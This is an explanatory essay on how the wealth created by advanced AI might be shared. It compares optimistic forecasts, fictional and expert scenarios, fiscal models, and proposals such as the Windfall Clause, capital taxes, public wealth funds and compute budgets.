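An economy rich enough to outbid poor people for their farmland could also afford to support them. Whether it does depends on who agrees to pay and who can enforce the agreement. The heads of two leading AI companies have described futures in which nearly everyone gains, and in 2026 both suggested policies that might help bring those futures about.

### The optimistic scenario

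In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Doctors could then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, reduce cancer deaths by 95% or more, and cure most mental illness. People might live to about 150. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year, because experiments take time and some can't start until others finish.

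He thinks that about half of these health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. Worldwide campaigns have eradicated smallpox, and a single-dose malaria vaccine would be much easier to distribute than drugs people must take each time they fall ill.

He is less confident about incomes. In what he calls a "dream scenario", poor countries grow by 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the natural spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. On his assumptions it would take slightly longer, because going from about $2,000 to about $13,000 at 20% a year takes just over ten years, or nearly twelve if the population grows by 2.5% a year. He stresses that none of this will happen by default.

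In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, as robots build more robots and data centres build more data centres. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would get rich so quickly that governments could consider policies they could never afford before. He wants researchers to solve alignment first, and then to make superintelligence "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

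Much of this depends on falling prices, as Kurzweil's argument about enhancement did. Cheap intelligence would help with some problems much more than others. A tenant facing eviction could get excellent legal advice for almost nothing but would still owe the rent.

Both men run companies that benefit when the public is hopeful about AI, but Amodei has also published a much darker essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). In it, he notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2% of American output, which would be about $600 billion today. Elon Musk had already passed that, and Amodei thinks AI could create personal fortunes in the trillions. He argues for heavier taxes on moral grounds, and warns billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

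### The same robots in two societies

Marshall Brain, who founded the website HowStuffWorks, wrote *Manna*, a story about two societies that have the same robots but different owners. In the story's America, a few rich people own the robots and nearly everyone else has lost their job. The government keeps the unemployed in windowless brown buildings made of terrafoam, a cheap material. They get a bed, a television and three acceptable meals a day. The robots are polite, but they drug anyone who insists on walking too far and return them to their room. Elections continue, but only candidates whom the rich support can get on the ballot.

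In the other society, Eric Renson sells a billion people one share each for $1,000. He uses the money to buy land in Australia, along with mines and factories around the world. Each shareholder gets 1,000 credits a week to spend on whatever the robots make, and many people don't use them all. The narrator gets out of terrafoam because his father bought him shares years earlier.

Unlike the people in terrafoam, who depend on what the owners choose to give them, the Australians live on what they own. But Brain's good society leaves out most of humanity, since a billion shares would cover only about one person in eight. Even its members give up a lot, because the system logs everyone's movements and newcomers must accept nine principles, one of which is "Obey the rules". Renson also equips his society for about $600 a person, though the world's physical capital now comes to about $50,000 a person.

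The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* uses a similar method, with five scenarios that each have two endings. In one scenario, "Plateau", AI progress slows and a leading company gambles on one last enormous training run. In the happier ending, the run brings only modest gains. Investors pull out, but good models already run on ordinary phones, open models keep prices low, and by 2029 almost anyone can use AI. In the other ending, the run succeeds. A rival releases a similar model openly, a group of researchers breaks its safeguards, and hackers use it to attack shops and local governments. Small businesses then have to buy protection from the companies that kept their models closed.

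In one scenario, open models make AI widely available. They spread its benefits in one ending, but in the other they spread the means of attack. Giving everyone the technology itself is safest while it is weak, but that is also when people gain least from it. In another scenario, "Big AI", a few companies control the most useful systems. In one ending, tireless digital workers bring growth but leave human workers behind. In the other, the companies are so powerful that even governments can't challenge them.

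### What sharing would cost

Suppose world output grows 100-fold and a small group of owners keeps 99% of it. Everyone else would share the remaining 1%, which would equal the whole world's output today, or about $14,000 per person. At 18% annual growth, the rate in Coefficient Giving's central case, output would grow 100-fold in about 28 years.

The early years would be much harder, as the table shows. It assumes 18% growth from the start and a constant population.

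| Years of 18% growth | World output compared with today | Yearly value of a 1% share, per person | Share that would equal today's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 times | $320 | 44% |
| 10 | 5.2 times | $730 | 19% |
| 20 | 27 times | $3,800 | 3.7% |
| 28 | 103 times | $14,400 | 1% |

Somebody who lost their job in year 5 couldn't live on $320 a year. A promise of 1% would need much larger support alongside it for the first decade or two, when many people might still earn some wages. If the world economy grew by only 5% a year, it would take 94 years to grow 100-fold.

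Economists who advise governments mostly consider far smaller changes. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) describe four scenarios for the United States over the next thirty years, without saying how likely each is. In the mildest, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth and everyone's income rises in proportion. In the second, productivity rises by the same amount but only the richest fifth gain. The third adds job losses that leave 2% fewer people in work. In the most extreme, productivity growth rises by one percentage point, 6% fewer people work, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth.

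In the mildest scenario, American output is 16% higher after thirty years, and federal debt reaches 136% of output instead of 175%. About three-quarters of the improvement in the debt ratio comes from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, the pensions of people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages, so pensioners would fall further behind workers. If Congress raised spending to keep pace with the economy, much of that improvement would disappear.

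In the second scenario, sharing would be expensive. If the richest fifth had half of all income before AI arrived, restoring everyone else's share would take half of the 16% gain, or about 7% of output by then. The United States now spends about 5% of its output on Social Security, its largest programme. Because sharing is cheap only if growth is enormous, Dynan and colleagues favour policies that would be useful in several scenarios. Their analysis leaves out the effects on other countries.

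### Why cheap sharing might still fail

Rich countries can already afford to share more than they do. In 1970 the United Nations asked them to give 0.7% of their national income in aid. In 2024 they gave 0.33%, and only four countries met the target.

Rivalry is one obstacle to sharing. People who only want to live well could give away nearly all of a trillion-dollar fortune, but those who want to be richer than everyone else would fall behind any rival who gave less. Countries competing for military power have the same problem. In the numerical example behind the 18% figure, people invest 56% of output. If one of two equal countries gave away 1% of its output and invested that much less, it would grow by 17.5% a year instead of 18%, and after 28 years its economy would be 11% smaller than the other's. If both gave the same share, neither would fall behind, but each would need a way to check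 that the other was giving.

Promises to share profits may also be hard to enforce by the time they matter. A company can easily promise to share profits that it will probably never make. If it does make them, the payment will be enormous, and the people owed it may no longer have the power to demand it. Owners who mean to share could prove it by handing over stock or land now, while courts and voters can still protect the transfer.

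Some goods also stay scarce however rich the world becomes. If outsiders have 1% of all income and everyone spends the same fraction of their income on land, outsiders end up with 1% of the land by value, even if their incomes would seem high today. The same is true of a human doctor's time or of influence over an election. Cash helps least with such goods, so people might also need guaranteed homes, land or votes.

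### Who would pay, receive and enforce

Four proposals come up most often, and they differ in who would be able to make the payments continue.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits | The companies' shareholders | Whoever the contract names, possibly people everywhere | Courts, mostly in the company's own country |
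| Worldwide tax on capital | Owners of capital | Residents of the countries that collect it, unless those countries share | National tax authorities that cooperate |
| Public wealth fund | AI companies or taxpayers | Citizens of the country that owns the fund | That country's legislature and courts |
| Access to computing power | AI companies, or governments that buy it from them | Anyone the provider agrees to serve | The provider, or a government that regulates it |

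#### The Windfall Clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, a commitment by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits they made. A company would sign it before it had such profits, when signing cost little and brought goodwill. The share it gave away would rise as its profits grew relative to world output.

Suppose a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, roughly what the most profitable companies earn now. It pays 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of profits above that. A company that earned $2.3 trillion, or 2% of today's world output, would pay about $240 billion. This is about $30 per person on Earth, so the clause would support people only if profits became far larger.

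Unlike most of these proposals, the Windfall Clause could reach people in every country. But it covers only companies that sign, and much of the profit might go to chip makers or to businesses that use AI. A company that signs could also renegotiate its commitment. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything above the cap to go to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025, long before most of the promised windfall could arrive, it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and left the nonprofit with about 26% of the company, a stake worth a great deal.

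#### A worldwide tax on capital

Trammell and Patel want the tax on capital to be worldwide because owners can avoid a local one by moving themselves or their money. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) describes a dispute over a local version in California, where Tom Steyer, a billionaire who was running for governor, endorsed a proposed state tax on billionaires and the current governor, Gavin Newsom, opposed it.

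A tax on billionaires could raise large sums even today. In a 2024 report for the G20 group of major economies, Gabriel Zucman estimated that a 2% yearly tax on the wealth of about 3,000 billionaires would raise $200 to $250 billion a year, roughly what rich countries give in aid. But most of the money would go to the countries where billionaires live, so a poor country like Mali would get little unless those countries passed it on.

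How governments use the revenue from a capital tax also matters. Suppose private owners hold all capital and each year pay 2% of their holdings, in shares, into a fund that belongs to everyone. If the fund and the private owners earn the same return, the fund will own half of all capital after about 35 years, however fast the economy grows. If governments spend the revenue each year instead, the public will never own any of the capital and will always depend on the tax.

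An early transfer might be enough by itself. Astral Codex Ten describes an argument that AI will give everyone equally good investment advice, so everyone will earn the same return and wealth inequality will stay at today's level. If that is right, a more equal distribution would also last. Trammell and Patel, however, expect the rich to earn more and save more, in which case the tax would have to continue.

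A worldwide tax needs the leading countries to take part. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits everywhere. The United States later objected, and in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main rules. If the owners of AI live mostly in one powerful country, that country could demand the same exemption.

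#### Public wealth funds

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and quicker help for people who lose their jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "early and exploratory". Moneywise reports that the fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and that governments and AI companies would work out together how to pay for it. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* supports the fund because it would spread ownership of the AI economy more widely.

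OpenAI then discussed giving the American government up to 5% of its shares to start the fund. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government*, the talks continued into June 2026 without final terms. Altman has suggested that every leading AI company do the same. Anthropic was worth $1.27 trillion after its first day on the stock market, and 5% of that would be about $190 for each American. If the company grew 100-fold, the stake would be worth $19,000 each, and that is also the future in which people would most need the money.

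*OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* objects that the offer is either "based on hype or not nearly enough to cover the damage", and that it creates perverse incentives. For instance, a government that owned shares in AI companies would lose money whenever it regulated them strictly. This is a real drawback, though any government that taxes AI profits has a similar conflict of interest.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, suggests universal capital accounts, through which each person would own investments directly. If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, he would also consider a basic income, funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. Before that, he wants governments to slow job losses by rewarding employers who keep staff and by topping up the pay of people who have to take worse jobs. A 2025 US law already provides small capital accounts, with $1,000 for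 every citizen born from 2025 to 2028. After 28 years, that $1,000 would be worth about $3,900 at 5% growth a year and $103,000 at 18%.

Alaska's oil fund shows that such payments can be cut even in a democracy. The fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half because the state was short of money, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to it. Unlike Alaskans, foreigners who received money from an American fund could not vote out a politician who cut their payments.

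OpenAI's document says that solutions "must ultimately be global" but focuses on the United States, according to The Decoder. A public wealth fund owned by one country would not help most of the people left behind unless that country's citizens chose to share.

#### Access to computing power

Altman has also suggested a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI, according to Kowatek's *Sam Altman admits that AI's benefits may not be widely distributed*. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, make a personal AGI for everyone on Earth one of the company's three main goals.

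Giving everyone basic access to AI would take little electricity. Altman put the energy for an average ChatGPT question at 0.34 watt-hours. At that rate, a hundred questions a day for everyone alive would take about 0.3% of the world's electricity, though AI agents that worked all day would need far more. It would be harder to reach the nearly four billion people who, by Microsoft's count, can't yet use AI.

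Using AI is also different from owning it. Advice from a personal AGI would be valuable to a farmer in Malawi, but it wouldn't pay for a tractor. If people could rent out the computing time they didn't use, their computing budget would also provide an income. Altman expects the price of intelligence to fall towards the price of electricity. If he is right, the right to ask a fixed number of questions would lose most of its resale value. A fixed share of the world's computing power would hold its value better, but would be much more expensive to give away.

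Whoever runs the computers can also withdraw the service, as Anthropic did when it switched off two models in June 2026. A poor country would be safer from this with its own data centre and an open model, although open models have the dangers that the Centre for Future Generations describes.

### Income without political power

Generous support alone would not mean that the gains were shared. Terrafoam would still be a capture if every resident had a villa, although someone who cares only about welfare might accept it. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Amodei worries in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracy may stop working once the economy no longer needs most people. If so, laws that protect their income would need the same safeguards against a coup as the rest of the constitution.

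Many experts share the worry about concentrated power. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel about power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits as a single risk. On average, experts rated its severity 3.47 out of 5. They gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, and 11% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. The risk was among the top three concerns, out of 24, for 23.5% of the experts. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, at 26.8%.

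The severity score is more informative than the exact ranking, because the five highest risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49. The fall from 18% to 11% doesn't show that any particular proposal would work, since each expert imagined their own precautions. The study also can't separate fear of concentrated power from fear of unequal incomes. The experts agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to this risk. For most of the 24 risks, they assigned the main responsibility to AI developers and governments, which would have to give up some of their own power to address this one.

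People outside the leading countries have never had a vote there, so their influence comes through their own governments, which can tax, bargain and refuse. A foreign dividend would make them richer but give them no influence over the country that paid it. Altman and Pachocki want both power and prosperity to be widely distributed, and they support an international organisation that could slow AI development when necessary. They don't explain how people in poor countries would influence its decisions.

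Amodei's plan involves other governments more, but with conditions. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and the benefits of AI among its members and denies chips to its adversaries. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, partly because staying outside would become unattractive.

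The conditions have a good purpose, but they would hurt people living under dictators they never chose. The coalition could reduce this harm by sending medicines and vaccines to every country and restricting only the chips and models that a government could use against its own people.
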